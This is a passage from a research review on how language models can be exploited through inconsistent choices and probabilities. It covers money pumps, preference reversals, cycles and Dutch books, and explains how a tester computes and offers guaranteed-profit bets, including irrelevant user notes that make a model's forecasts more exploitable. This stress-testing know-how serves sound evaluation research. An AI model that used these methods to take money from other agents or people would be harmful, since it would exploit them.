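The 48.4% inconsistency rate is partly systematic, even though random answers would give a similar rate of 50%. Random answers would produce the two contradictions equally often, but the models made the typical human one at least four times as often as the other. The difference between the first two rows, 29 percentage points at the lowest setting and 20 at the highest, is a cautious estimate of the systematic part.

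The experiment also included eight pairs in which one gamble was better than the other. The models were rarely inconsistent on these dominance checks, so they could compare gambles when there was a right answer. Their choices and prices conflicted when one gamble offered a higher chance of winning and the other offered a larger prize.

Risk aversion doesn't explain the reversals, because a consistent risk-averse agent would choose the safer gamble and also price it higher. One explanation from research on people is that choosing draws attention to the probabilities, whereas pricing draws attention to the amounts of money. Another possibility is that the models have several ways of answering, each consistent on its own, and switch between them.

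All four models were more consistent at the highest reasoning setting. Claude improved the most and GPT-5.5 the least. On average, the models also wrote about ten times as much visible text at that setting, which might itself have improved consistency. But Gemini improved even though its visible answers became slightly shorter. Tak and colleagues likewise found that reasoning improves compliance with the axioms of expected utility.

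### The trades that a reversal would permit

Suppose the safer gamble is an 80% chance of $12 and the riskier one a 30% chance of $32. Each is worth $9.60 on average. A model chooses the safer gamble, but would sell it for $9 and the riskier one for $11. If it starts with $100, an exploiter could offer the following trades:

| Trade | Gamble held afterwards | Cash afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | None | $100.00 |
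| Buys the riskier gamble for $10.80 | Riskier | $89.20 |
| Swaps it for the safer gamble | Safer | $89.20 |
| Sells the safer gamble for $9.20 | None | $98.40 |

The model has lost $1.60 before anyone draws a winning number. If its trades always matched its answers, an exploiter who knew its prices could complete this cycle of trades in at most about a quarter of cases at the highest reasoning setting, and in about 39% at the lowest.

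Those figures are implied exploitability. The first trade requires the model to buy a gamble, but the models stated selling prices, and the experiment didn't test whether they would buy at those prices. If a model would sell a gamble for $11 but pay no more than $9 for it, the exploiter makes no profit. The endowment effect produces such a gap in people, but models that reason may be willing to pay more for a gamble than they would sell it for, which would make the pump easier to run.

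An exploiter could avoid the purchase by finding a model that already owns the riskier gamble. The model would swap it for the safer one and sell that for $9.20. It would have given up a gamble it had priced at $11, but this isn't a certain loss, because the riskier gamble would have paid nothing 70% of the time.

### Cycles among gambles

Detecting a preference reversal requires two kinds of question, but a cycle can appear in choices alone. In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) looked for cycles in the choices of ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, Meta's open-weight models, using five sets of gambles from earlier experiments on people. In one set, the prize falls from $5.00 to $4.00 in steps of 25 cents as the chance of winning rises from 7/24 to 11/24.

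People can form cyclic preferences among gambles like these. The chances of winning in neighboring gambles differ by only 1/24, so a person may ignore the difference and choose the larger prize. The difference between the first and last gambles is too large to ignore, so the same person may choose the one with better odds.

Song and colleagues collected 60,000 choices, each a single token from a model with no memory of the other questions. They varied the format, writing probabilities as fractions or percentages and prizes with a dollar sign, with the word "dollars" or as bare numbers. This gave 300 combinations of model, gamble set and format. For each one, they tested two definitions of transitivity for an agent whose answers vary:

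- *Weak stochastic transitivity* concerns majority choices. If the model picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it must pick A over C at least half the time.
- *The mixture model* assumes that the model draws a complete ranking at random for each answer. For sets of up to five gambles, this requires that the probability of A over B, plus that of B over C, minus that of A over C, is never more than 1.

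The two definitions can disagree about the same choices. If a model picks A over B and B over C 90% of the time, but A over C only 60% of the time, the sum is 1.2, so its choices don't fit the mixture model, even though its majority choices contain no cycle. Goldstein's imaginary model picks A over B and B over C 60% of the time, but A over C only 40% of the time. The sum is 0.8, so its choices fit the mixture model, but its majority choices form a cycle.

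Across the 600 tests, Song and colleagues found substantial evidence of a violation in 11, meaning that the data were at least 3.16 times as likely without the transitivity constraint as with it. Ten were violations of the mixture model, and one was a violation of weak stochastic transitivity, the kind of violation a money pump requires. That one came from Llama 3 8B Instruct, in the format with percentages and dollar signs. The same format accounted for six of the 11 violations, although it changed only how the gambles were presented.

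All the violations came from the chat and instruct versions, which Meta had trained further to hold conversations and follow instructions. This does not show that the base versions were more rational. Song and colleagues pooled the two orders of each question, so a model that guessed, or always picked the first gamble, would appear to choose each gamble about half the time. The mixture model allows this pattern, because drawing at random from all possible rankings gives the same result. The tests tended to favor the mixture model for the base versions, as expected if they were answering partly at random.

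### Cycles among investments

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested twelve models on choices between investment portfolios, each with an expected return and a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the return varies). The models again answered with a single token in isolated sessions. Buchanan and Foster read the scores that each open-weight model gave to the possible answers, and for the other models they repeated each question many times.

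No model favored a portfolio with both a lower return and a higher risk. Cyclic preferences were also rare. The transitivity score is the share of cases in which a model that ranks A above B and B above C also ranks A above C. It ranged from 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 1.000 for four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. Random answers would score 0.5, because the third comparison would go the right way half the time.

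The models did much worse when only the presentation changed. Buchanan and Foster offered them the same portfolio as both option A and option B. A model that treats the two alike scores 1, and one that always picks the same label scores 0. They also measured whether adding a third portfolio, worse than both of the others, changed the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other. A score of 1 on this test means the odds stayed the same.

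| Model | Transitivity | Treats identical options alike | Ignores a worse third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.957 | 0.014 | 0.644 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |

Buchanan and Foster argue that picking the same label every time is harmless when the options are identical, since the model gets the same portfolio either way. They also report that the bias appears only when the portfolios match exactly. If so, even a small fee might stop a model from swapping one item for an identical one.

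The transitivity scores, however, are averaged over both orders of the options in each question, so they can hide order-dependent choices that an exploiter would encounter. When two portfolios are almost equally attractive, the order could determine which one the model takes, and the exploiter could reverse the order to get the model to swap back.

The third option gives an exploiter another way to take money from a model. A score of 0.122, like Gemma 4's, is what a model would get if the extra portfolio multiplied or divided its odds of picking A over B by about 15. If a model picked A 75% of the time, or at odds of three to one, a shift of that size toward B would reduce this to about 17%. An exploiter could show the extra portfolio when offering B in exchange for A, hide it when offering A in exchange for B, and charge a small fee for each swap.

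This pump needs no cycle among three items, so a search for circular triads would miss it. It probably wouldn't earn much. Buchanan and Foster find that a model's ranking of the options is more stable than the strength of its preferences, and that the instability shows only when the options are close. The model then has little reason to pay for a swap. For a simulation, this suggests giving agents frequent but small mistakes between similar options, and very few between options that clearly differ. Irrelevant details also affect probabilities, and Andrews and Sarkar find that such details can make a model's forecasts far more exploitable.

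Both studies tested models that answered immediately, without reasoning. The reversal experiment gives some reason to expect that models would contradict themselves less if they reasoned before answering.

### Budget choices

Economists also test rationality by giving people a budget and a list of prices and seeing what they buy. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* gives a simple example of contradictory choices. A shopper buys one apple and two pears when apples cost $1 and pears cost $2. Later, when apples cost $2 and pears cost $1, the shopper buys two apples and one pear. Both times the shopper spends $5, although the other basket would have cost $4. The first purchase suggests that the shopper prefers the first basket, and the second suggests the opposite.

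An exploiter who starts with the first basket in stock can sell it to the shopper for $5 and buy the second basket for $4. When prices change, the exploiter sells the second basket for $5 and buys the first one back for $4, ending with the same stock and $2 more. The shopper has paid $10 for two baskets that would have cost $8 in the other order, so the purchases are a dominated sequence.

The critical cost efficiency index measures how far budgets would have to shrink before such contradictions disappeared. In the example it is 0.8, because the rejected basket cost 80% of what the shopper spent. In a 2023 study reviewed by Andrews, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 budgets to divide in decisions about risk, time, sharing with others and food. The average index was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than for people in similar experiments. An index of 0.997 means contradictions would disappear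 if budgets shrank by about 0.3%.

That was an impressive score for an early model, but it doesn't show that GPT-3.5 was hard to exploit in general. The tests involved only two goods and fairly few budgets, and Andrews expects tests with more of both to be more demanding. Andrews also cites Wen (2025), who found that models made substantially more contradictory purchases when told to act as a specialist, such as a biotechnology expert. Researchers who assign roles to simulated agents should therefore test the model in those roles.

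### The money pump index

The efficiency index measures how much budgets must shrink, whereas Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011) measure how much money a shopper could lose through contradictory purchases. Their money pump index is the profit an exploiter could make from a cycle of such purchases, divided by what the shopper spent on them. For the apples and pears, this is $2 out of $10, or 20%. They applied the index to records of household food purchases and found many contradictions, but most were not severe.

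A long record of purchases may contain many cycles, and researchers summarize them in different ways. Suppose a record has three separate cycles, in which an exploiter could take $2 of the $10 spent, $1 of $20 and $0.50 of $25, or 20%, 5% and 2%. Echenique, Lee and Shum use the mean or the median, which are 9% and 5% here. Smeulders and colleagues (2013) use the maximum, 20%. The median describes a typical cycle, while the maximum is more relevant when an exploiter can pick the best opportunity.

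*Revealed preference with optimal transport* instead proposes counting all the money an exploiter could make by supplying the shopper's purchases in the cheapest possible order. This total can be positive even when the purchases don't contradict each other. Suppose a shopper buys one kilogram of rice at $1 and later two kilograms at $2 each, spending $5. Buying two kilograms at the low price and one at the high price would have cost only $4, so the total money pump is $1. But the shopper may have bought more the second time because they had more to spend.

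This matters for tests of language models because the tester sets the budgets. If the tester gives a model $1 in the first round and $4 in the second, the model has to buy the rice in the expensive order. The total would count that as a $1 loss, even though the model did nothing irrational. Echenique, Lee and Shum's index is better for tests with assigned budgets because it counts only contradictory purchases. But Andrews points out that a small change in what the model buys can make the index jump.

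The total is more useful for a simulated buyer that decides when and how much to buy. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* proves that an exploiter who knows only how often each price and each basket occurs can earn, in the long run, the same average profit per period as one who foresees every price and purchase. A simulation can therefore use this measure without giving the exploiter perfect foresight.

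### Repairs

Andrews credits Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (*Dutch Books and Money Pumps*, 2025) with observing that an exploiter can build money pumps from a language model's intransitive preferences and Dutch books from its incoherent probabilities. Their remedy is to post-process the model's answers.

Suppose a model picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 80% of the time and C over A 60% of the time. In a simple version of this idea, a program between the model and the exploiter would reverse the weakest preference, which leaves the ranking A, B, C. It would then reject a swap of A for C, and the pump would stop at the first offer. The program would have to apply the same ranking in every session, because a ranking recalculated each time from a few answers might change, and the exploiter could profit from the changes.

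Training can also change the preferences themselves. Buchanan and Foster trained two versions of Llama 3.1 (8B) to follow specified attitudes to risk, one close to neutral and one more cautious. Both versions treated identical portfolios almost equally, with scores of about 0.99, up from 0.836. The nearly neutral version also reached perfect transitivity. But in the cautious version, transitivity fell from 0.994 to 0.958, and the score for ignoring a worse third option fell from 0.920 to 0.800. Training a model to follow a utility function doesn't guarantee that its choices will be free of cycles, so testers should measure the model again afterward.

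### Which studies made the trades

Only the three experiments with volunteers measured realised exploitability.

| Study | Who made the choices | Basis of the result | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985) | People | Trades that exploited preference reversals | Realised |
| Chu and Chu (1990) | People | Repeated trades with the same participants | Realised |
| Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003) | People | Trades in a market, alongside hypothetical choices | Realised in the market only |
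| Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025) | Language models | Pumps and Dutch books built from inconsistent answers, as Andrews describes them | Implied |
| Preference-reversal experiment (2026) | Four language models | Choices and selling prices from separate sessions | Implied |
| Song and colleagues | Ten Llama versions | Choices between gambles | Implied |
| Buchanan and Foster | Twelve language models | Choices between portfolios | Implied |
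| Chen and colleagues (2023) | GPT-3.5 | Division of budgets between two goods | Implied |
| Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011) | Households | Records of food purchases | Implied |

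## Tests with bets and stated probabilities

A betting test measures the largest profit that someone could guarantee by betting at odds set by a model's stated probabilities. The tester chooses events with known logical links, asks the model for the probability of each, lists every way the events could turn out, and calculates which bets guarantee that profit. The tester doesn't need to know which events happen, so the test also works for events years in the future.

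### Finding the most profitable bets

To test whether a model's stated probabilities contradict one another, the tester must ask about events that are logically related. These can be an event and its opposite, an event and a broader one that includes it, a set of outcomes exactly one of which must occur, or one event worded in two ways. A model can give any probabilities to unrelated events, such as rain in Boston tomorrow and a strike in Lyon next year, without contradicting itself. The tester can ask the questions in separate sessions or in one conversation, and *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) does both.

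Next, the tester lists the outcomes that the events can distinguish. Andrews and Sarkar divide a stock's next-day return into four ranges, which gives four outcomes and 14 events, because an event can be any combination of ranges except none or all four. The list of outcomes grows quickly with the number of days, and the same ranges give 256 outcomes over four days.

Suppose there are n events. Write pᵢ for the model's probability for event i, and let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. The exploiter chooses a stake bᵢ for each event. A positive stake buys that many contracts from the model, each costing pᵢ and paying 1 if the event happens. A negative stake sells contracts to the model at the same price. In outcome j, the exploiter's profit is the sum of bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) over all the events. The linear program finds the stakes that make this profit as large as possible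 in the exploiter's worst outcome:

> maximise t, subject to
>
> b₁(M₁ⱼ − p₁) + … + bₙ(Mₙⱼ − pₙ) ≥ t for every outcome j, and
>
> |b₁| + … + |bₙ| ≤ 1.

Here t is the exploiter's guaranteed profit, and its maximum is the arbitrage profit. The last condition limits the total stake to one unit, since otherwise the exploiter could double the profit by doubling every bet. If the arbitrage profit is zero, the probabilities are coherent, and, as Andrews points out, no further test of the same answers can show them to be irrational.

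The arbitrage profit also equals the distance from the model's forecast p to the nearest coherent forecast, where distance means the largest gap on any single event. The profit can't exceed this distance because, if a coherent forecast q were right, the exploiter's average profit would be the sum of bᵢ(qᵢ − pᵢ). With one unit to stake, that sum can't exceed the largest gap between q and p. A guaranteed profit can't exceed the average profit, so it can't exceed that gap for any coherent q, including the nearest one.

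The exploiter can also reach this limit. If it knew which coherent forecast was right, it could bet the whole unit on the event with the largest gap and earn that gap on average. The minimax theorem, a result about contests between two opponents, implies that the exploiter can guarantee a profit equal to the distance without this knowledge by spreading the unit over several bets. In the earlier example of 0.6 and 0.5, the nearest coherent forecast is 0.55 and 0.45. Each probability has to move by 0.05, which equals the arbitrage profit.

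*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) gives a short proof of the same result and credits earlier work, including a 2015 paper by De Bona and Finger. The kind of distance depends on how the tester limits the stakes. According to *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026), De Bona and Finger limited each bet separately, which makes the guaranteed profit equal to a weighted sum of the gaps. With a limit of one unit per bet, 0.6 and 0.5 give a profit of 0.10 instead of 0.05, so two studies that limit stakes differently can report different profits for identical answers.

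### A worked example

In one case from Andrews and Sarkar, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that a stock's return would fall between −1 and 0, and 0.3833 that it would fall between 0 and 1. Returns here are in units of the stock's recent standard deviation. In another session, the model gave 0.8167 to the whole range from −1 to 1. The two parts add up to 0.7833, so the model priced the whole 0.0334 above its parts. The exploiter buys a third of a contract on each part and sells a third of a contract on the whole:

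| Bet | Cash at the start | If the return is −1 to 0 | If it is 0 to 1 | If it is outside both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys ⅓ of "−1 to 0" at 0.4000 | −0.1333 | +0.3333 | 0 | 0 |
| Buys ⅓ of "0 to 1" at 0.3833 | −0.1278 | 0 | +0.3333 | 0 |
| Sells ⅓ of "−1 to 1" at 0.8167 | +0.2722 | −0.3333 | −0.3333 | 0 |
| Total | +0.0111 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The exploiter makes a profit of 0.0111 whatever the stock does. In the nearest coherent forecast, the first two probabilities are 0.0111 higher and the third is 0.0111 lower, which closes the gap of 0.0334. The model also gave probabilities for 11 other events, but betting on those wouldn't have increased the guaranteed profit.

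The three probabilities equal 24/60, 23/60 and 49/60. The prompt listed the stock's last 60 returns, so the model probably counted how many fell in each range and made a mistake in at least one session.

### Fifteen models and a hundred stock-days

Andrews and Sarkar drew 50 trading dates between August and December 2025 and two stocks for each date. In the basic prompt, they gave the model a stock's last 60 daily returns without naming the company and asked for the probability, to four decimal places, of one of the 14 events. The models ran at their providers' default reasoning settings. They collected 365,100 answers but never offered a model a bet, so every profit they report is implied.

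GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest average arbitrage profit of the 15 models, at 0.002067 per unit staked. Its profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six. Rounding alone could produce a profit of at most 0.00005. Mistral Small 3.2 had the highest average, 0.1994. The profit also measures how far a model's answers are from being coherent, so making Mistral Small 3.2's answers coherent would require changing at least one of the 14 probabilities by about 20 percentage points on average.

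The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate. Andrews and Sarkar measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). The models' rankings on coherence and accuracy had a correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But the models were about equally accurate, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216, while the average profit an exploiter could make from them differed by a factor of almost 100.

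Further tests on GPT-OSS-120B added questions that linked two stocks, such as the probability that both would fall sharply on the same day. These raised the average profit by 0.0024, more than the whole profit in the basic test. Some increase was likely, because the exploiter can ignore added events, so they can never lower the arbitrage profit. To separate the effect of the links from the effect of asking more questions, Andrews and Sarkar compared sets of eight questions. In half the sets, some of the joint events added up exactly to one of the single events. Those sets gave profits about 0.001 higher for two stocks and 0.002 higher for two days of the same stock.

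They also varied how they asked the 14 basic questions:

| Change to the questions | Effect on GPT-OSS-120B's arbitrage profit |
|---|---|
| States how many of the 60 returns fell in each range | Lower |
| Tells the model to count the returns itself and then use its judgment | Much higher |
| Names the company | Somewhat higher |
| Names the company and adds a news headline | Much higher |
| Asks about an event and its opposite together | Lower |
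| Asks about two less closely related events together | Higher |
| Asks about all 14 events together | Almost zero |
| Averages up to five answers to each question | Slightly lower |
| Adds an irrelevant note from the user | Higher for most notes, by up to about ten times |

The first two rows fit the guess about miscounting. A model that is given the counts can use the same numbers in every session, whereas one that has to count for itself can get a different total each time. If that guess is right, telling a model to follow a sensible procedure can make it easier to exploit, unless it can carry out the procedure reliably.

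Averaging helped little because 95% of the answers were the same in all five runs. An exploiter could therefore learn the model's prices in one set of sessions and expect the same prices in another.

The most damaging irrelevant note came from a user who admitted to knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of about 70%. A note like this may pull every answer towards 70%, so the answers for an event and its opposite add up to more than 1. A user's optimism about the stock had a similarly large effect, and even a mention of having had coffee that morning raised the profit. The user sent the same note with every question in a set. A real exploiter could do at least as well by adding a note only where it moved the price in a useful direction.

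All of these variations used GPT-OSS-120B, which Andrews and Sarkar chose partly because it seemed especially coherent in early trials. Less coherent models might respond differently.

### Other measures of incoherence

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025) also calculates a guaranteed profit, but the price moves as the exploiter trades. The paper treats the model's probabilities as the opening prices of a logarithmic market maker, an automated trader that raises its price as people buy. An exploiter who moves a price from p to q receives log q − log p if the event happens, and log(1 − q) − log(1 − p) if it doesn't. One of these amounts is negative, so the exploiter pays in that case. Because each contract costs more than the one before, the profit stays finite without a limit on stakes. The arbitrage metric is the largest total profit the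 exploiter can guarantee by choosing the new prices.

If a model gives probability a to an event and b to its opposite, the logarithmic metric is −2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)). For 0.5 and 0.6 this is about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues use as the threshold for failing a check. For 0.89 and 0.01 it is about 0.057. Both pairs miss a total of 1 by 0.10, so the linear program gives 0.05 for each. The logarithmic metric is higher for the second pair because it is more sensitive to errors near 0 and 1. The linear program is better for measuring what a model would lose on bets of fixed size.

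Paleka and colleagues tested eight models from 2024 on ten kinds of logical link. The 2024 preprint of their paper, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, gives detailed results for OpenAI's o1-mini. On questions from forecasting websites, it failed 58% of the checks on an event and its opposite, 56% of those on two wordings of the same question, and only 24% of those on two events and their conjunction (both happening). Newer models may do much better, but the variation in these rates shows that a single kind of check can't measure how exploitable a model is.

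Some checks also predicted accuracy better than others. For a check on conditional probabilities, the correlation between inconsistency and forecasting error was 0.92 on the website questions and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. For a check on an event and its opposite, the correlation was 0.60 on the website questions and −0.36 on the news questions.

Paleka and colleagues then built a program that prompts a model with several logically related questions and adjusts the answers to remove the arbitrage. It made forecasts more consistent on the relations it used, but didn't reliably make them more consistent on other relations or more accurate. So coherence and accuracy may be correlated because more capable models tend to be better at both. Someone trying to exploit a forecaster that uses such a program could look for a relation the program doesn't cover.

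A bettor can sometimes profit from a model just by asking it the same question in different ways. Dragonevskiy measured small models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and found their probabilities close to coherent within one question format. Bets across formats, or on a claim and its negation, could guarantee a profit of up to 0.15 per unit staked. Dragonevskiy offers an explanation in which two writers in a model's training text disagree about a claim and have different styles. A model that predicts the text perfectly might give the claim a probability of 0.6 after a question in the first style and 0.4 after one in the second, so a bettor could buy a contract from it at 0.4 and sell it back at 0.6. More training on the same kind of text would not remove the difference, because the style does help to predict what comes next.

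*Rethinking LLM Confidence*, by Matta, Naphade and Zou, introduces CoherenceBench, which tests whether a model's confidence in its own answers obeys the rules of probability. Their *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the tests in more detail. One test pairs a two-step question, such as where the director of a certain film was born, with an easier version that names the director. Answering the full question correctly entails answering the easier version correctly, so the model shouldn't be more confident about the full question. A Qwen model with 30 billion parameters broke this rule 31% of the time.

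In that result, "confidence" is the share of 16 sampled answers that agreed with each other. When the same model had to give its confidence as a number, it broke the rule only 4.9% of the time, because it rated almost everything as nearly certain. But its confidences in the different answers to one question, which should add up to 1, missed that total by about 5 on average. A betting test should therefore include sets of outcomes where exactly one must occur. Otherwise, a model that gives 99% to everything will look coherent. Agreement between samples also can't replace a stated price, because the model never offered to bet at it.

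Matta, Naphade and Zou also trained a model with a penalty for being open to Dutch books. This improved coherence more than training for accurate probabilities did, including on material unlike the training data.

### Coherent parts, incoherent whole

Many AI agents divide a task among several models, which may be incoherent together even if each is coherent alone. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) gives an example in which four specialists forecast which sector would produce the largest American AI flotation of 2026. Each specialist saw only one sector, and the four sectors covered every possibility. The specialists' probabilities added up to 2.50. An exploiter could sell the agent one contract on each sector for a total of 2.50 and pay out 1, for a guaranteed profit of 1.50, or 0.375 per unit staked.

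Kotawala tested 1,876 sets of linked questions with a panel of four models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 70B. A program first adjusted each model's forecasts to make them coherent, then took the forecast for each question from a model chosen at random, so any incoherence in the combined forecasts came from combining the models. The combined forecasts were incoherent in 94% of the sets where exactly one outcome had to occur, 66% of those with an event and its opposite, 43% of those with "A or B", and 33% of those with "A and B".

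Using stronger models made the contradictions smaller, but not less common. With Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick, 98% of the sets in which exactly one outcome could happen were incoherent, while the average straight-line distance to the nearest coherent forecast fell from 0.118 to 0.072. Contradictions also remained when four separate runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced the four models, with 22% to 60% of the distance left, depending on the kind of link.

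When Kotawala showed each specialist the other outcomes, the rule that the probabilities must add up to 1, and the other specialists' forecasts on 20 of the sets, the average distance fell from 0.519 to 0.298. A program can remove the incoherence entirely by moving the combined forecast to the nearest coherent one. For the four specialists, this means subtracting 0.375 from each probability. However, the program has to know how the questions are linked, and nobody may have written that down in a free-form conversation between models.

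Kotawala also calculated how much the incoherence would have cost a bettor on 1,770 bets with known results. The bettor divides its money among the outcomes in proportion to the agent's probabilities. Using the repaired forecasts improved the bettor's result by 0.115 nats per bet (a nat is a unit on the natural logarithm scale), which is like multiplying its payout by about 1.12 each time. Regret was highest, at 0.221 nats, for the quarter of bets with the most incoherent forecasts, and was zero for the more coherent half.

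This regret depends heavily on how the bettor uses the forecasts. On the 1,252 bets with exactly one winning outcome, the repair gained the proportional bettor 0.168 nats, but gained only 0.006 nats for bettors whose own rules corrected the contradictions before betting. Anyone who gives simulated agents incoherent probabilities therefore also has to specify how the agents turn those probabilities into bets. The regret is an average over actual results, not a loss that an exploiter could guarantee. It also isn't realised exploitability, because a formula placed the bets.

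### Offering the bets one at a time

To measure realised exploitability, the tester offers the model the bets that the linear program has found. In the worked example, with contracts that pay $100 and a starting balance of $100, the offers would go like this:

| Offer to the model | Reply | Cash | Still to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | $100.00 | Nothing |
| Sell a contract on "−1 to 0" for $40.00 | Accepts | $140.00 | Owes $100 if the return is −1 to 0 |
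| Sell a contract on "0 to 1" for $38.33 | Accepts | $178.33 | Owes $100 if the return is −1 to 1 |
| Buy a contract on "−1 to 1" for $81.67 | Accepts | $96.66 | Nothing, because the contracts cancel out |

The model has lost $3.34, and the tester doesn't have to wait for the stock market to find out.

A model has no reason to accept a bet at exactly its own price, so the tester should improve each offer slightly. If the model gets 50 cents more for each contract it sells and pays 50 cents less for the one it buys, it still loses $1.84. The exploiter can give away up to $1.11 per contract (the arbitrage profit of 0.0111 times $100) before the profit disappears. The arbitrage profit is the largest discount per unit staked that an exploiter can offer on every bet without losing money. A low arbitrage profit therefore protects a model by leaving the exploiter less to gain and less room to make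 the bets attractive. Based on the figures for GPT-OSS-120B, a model that accepted only bets improved by more than $1 per $100 contract would have been safe on 94 of the 100 stock-days.

The tester should record which bets the model takes, because the model is certain to lose only if it takes all of them. A model that accepts the first two offers and refuses the third will finish with either $78.33 or $178.33, so the exploiter risks a loss too. Such runs belong in a separate column, as do incomplete cycles of a money pump.

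Sets with few bets are easier to complete. A model that accepts each offer 90% of the time will complete a set of three bets 73% of the time, but a set of eight only 43% of the time. It may therefore be worth accepting a smaller implied profit to keep the set short. Starting with the bet the model is most likely to refuse also helps, since a refusal then leaves no bets open.

The tester can take prices from the model's answers in earlier sessions, which tests whether those answers predict how the model will trade. Alternatively, the tester can ask for the model's probability just before each offer and then decide whether to buy or sell. This is closer to what a real exploiter would do, and it allows the sequential Dutch books that *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* analyzes.

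The controls for agreeable models also apply here. For example, the tester can offer to sell the model a contract for $50 after it valued the contract at $40, or present the three bets as a single deal.

### Why the realised loss may be smaller or larger

A model that accepts bets may still lose less than its answers imply if it requires a margin on each bet. Traders usually buy at one price and sell at a higher one. Dragonevskiy restates the statistician Peter Walley's result that such prices rule out a sure loss if, and only if, some coherent forecast lies between the buying and selling prices for every event. In the worked example, a margin of $1.12 on either side of each price would be enough to rule out a sure loss. Seeing its earlier bets may also protect the model, just as answering all 14 questions together made GPT-OSS-120B almost perfectly coherent.

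A model that takes bets that are bad by its own probabilities may lose more than its answers imply. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tested six small models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families for this kind of mistake. Each model first read a description of a case and estimated a probability, such as the probability that a student would drop out. In a new session, it read the same description and the cost of each possible mistake, gave a probability again, and chose whether to act. If helping a student unnecessarily costs 100 and failing to help one who would drop out costs 1,000, the model should help if its probability of dropout is at least 100/1,100, or about 9%. Some versions presented the same decision as a bet or a trade.

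When the models answered without reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had stated in the same reply. The stated probabilities also changed once the costs appeared, by roughly 0.16 to 0.24 more than chance variation would explain. With changes that large, earlier answers could poorly predict the prices at which such models would trade. A model may refuse bets that an exploiter calculates from those answers, or it may accept even worse terms.

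These mistakes probably help the exploiter more than they hurt it, because the exploiter chooses which bets to offer. A model that will buy a contract for $50 and sell it for $40 is certain to lose $10. The linear program can't find this loss because it uses only the stated probabilities.

The gap between the probabilities models state and the decisions they make may be smaller in stronger models. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked models for the probability of a diagnosis and, in a separate session, for a decision about the same patient. If the stated probability reflected all of a model's information about the diagnosis, also knowing its decision would not help predict whether the patient had the condition. The decisions did improve the predictions, but only slightly for the strongest models. However, the models were making decisions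 about patients, with no opponent looking for bets they would get wrong.

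## How reasoning, shared context and tools change the result

A model may avoid a losing series of trades because it reasons more before each reply, because it can see its earlier trades, or because it has a tool such as a calculator or a trade record. The evidence is strongest for seeing earlier answers, although it comes from stated probabilities rather than trades. Reasoning reduces contradictions but doesn't remove them. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether tools help a model refuse a money pump.

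### More computation before the answer

A reasoning model writes out its thinking before it gives a final answer. Some models let the user turn this on or off, so a tester can compare results with and without reasoning on the same model.

Tak and colleagues compared models with and without reasoning on four axioms that together guarantee that an agent's choices fit some expected-utility function. The questions covered money and ethics:

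- *Completeness.* The model must give the same answer whichever option comes first, and may not call the options incomparable.
- *Transitivity.* Its choices among three options must not form a cycle.
- *Continuity.* The model chooses between a sure $20 and a gamble that pays either $30 or $10. As the chance of $30 rises from 0% to 100% in steps of five points, the model should switch to the gamble once and not switch back.
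- *Independence.* If it prefers $30 to $20, it should also prefer a 67% chance of $30 to a 67% chance of $20 when both gambles otherwise pay $10.

Models met the basic requirements more often with reasoning on, across model families and sizes. Tak and colleagues concluded that models without reasoning often fail even these requirements, and dropped those models from the part of the study that estimated preferences.

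In the continuity and independence questions, the model was told to maximize its money, so these questions partly test arithmetic. But the reasoning models also tended to pick the higher expected payoff without being told to. An agent that always does this can't have cyclic preferences among money gambles. Reasoning may therefore keep a model's choices consistent by replacing a taste with a calculation. This could work less well where no calculation settles the choice, such as between a fast translation tool and an accurate one. Even with money gambles, the four models in the preference-reversal experiment still contradicted themselves at their highest reasoning settings.

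Even with reasoning, Qwen 3 (4B) strongly preferred a known 50% chance of winning to an unknown chance, which might make it exploitable. For example, suppose an agent holds two tickets on a ball drawn from an urn with an unknown mix of red and black balls. One pays $100 if the ball is red and the other pays $100 if it is black, so the pair is worth exactly $100. An exploiter offers to exchange them, for $2 each, for the same two tickets on an urn that is half red and half black. If the agent is willing to pay that much to avoid the unknown mix, it accepts both swaps and ends up with a pair still worth exactly $100 and $4 less in cash. Tak and colleagues didn't offer such swaps, and the two options in their questions had equal expected payoffs, so the model may have preferred the known chance without being willing to pay for it.

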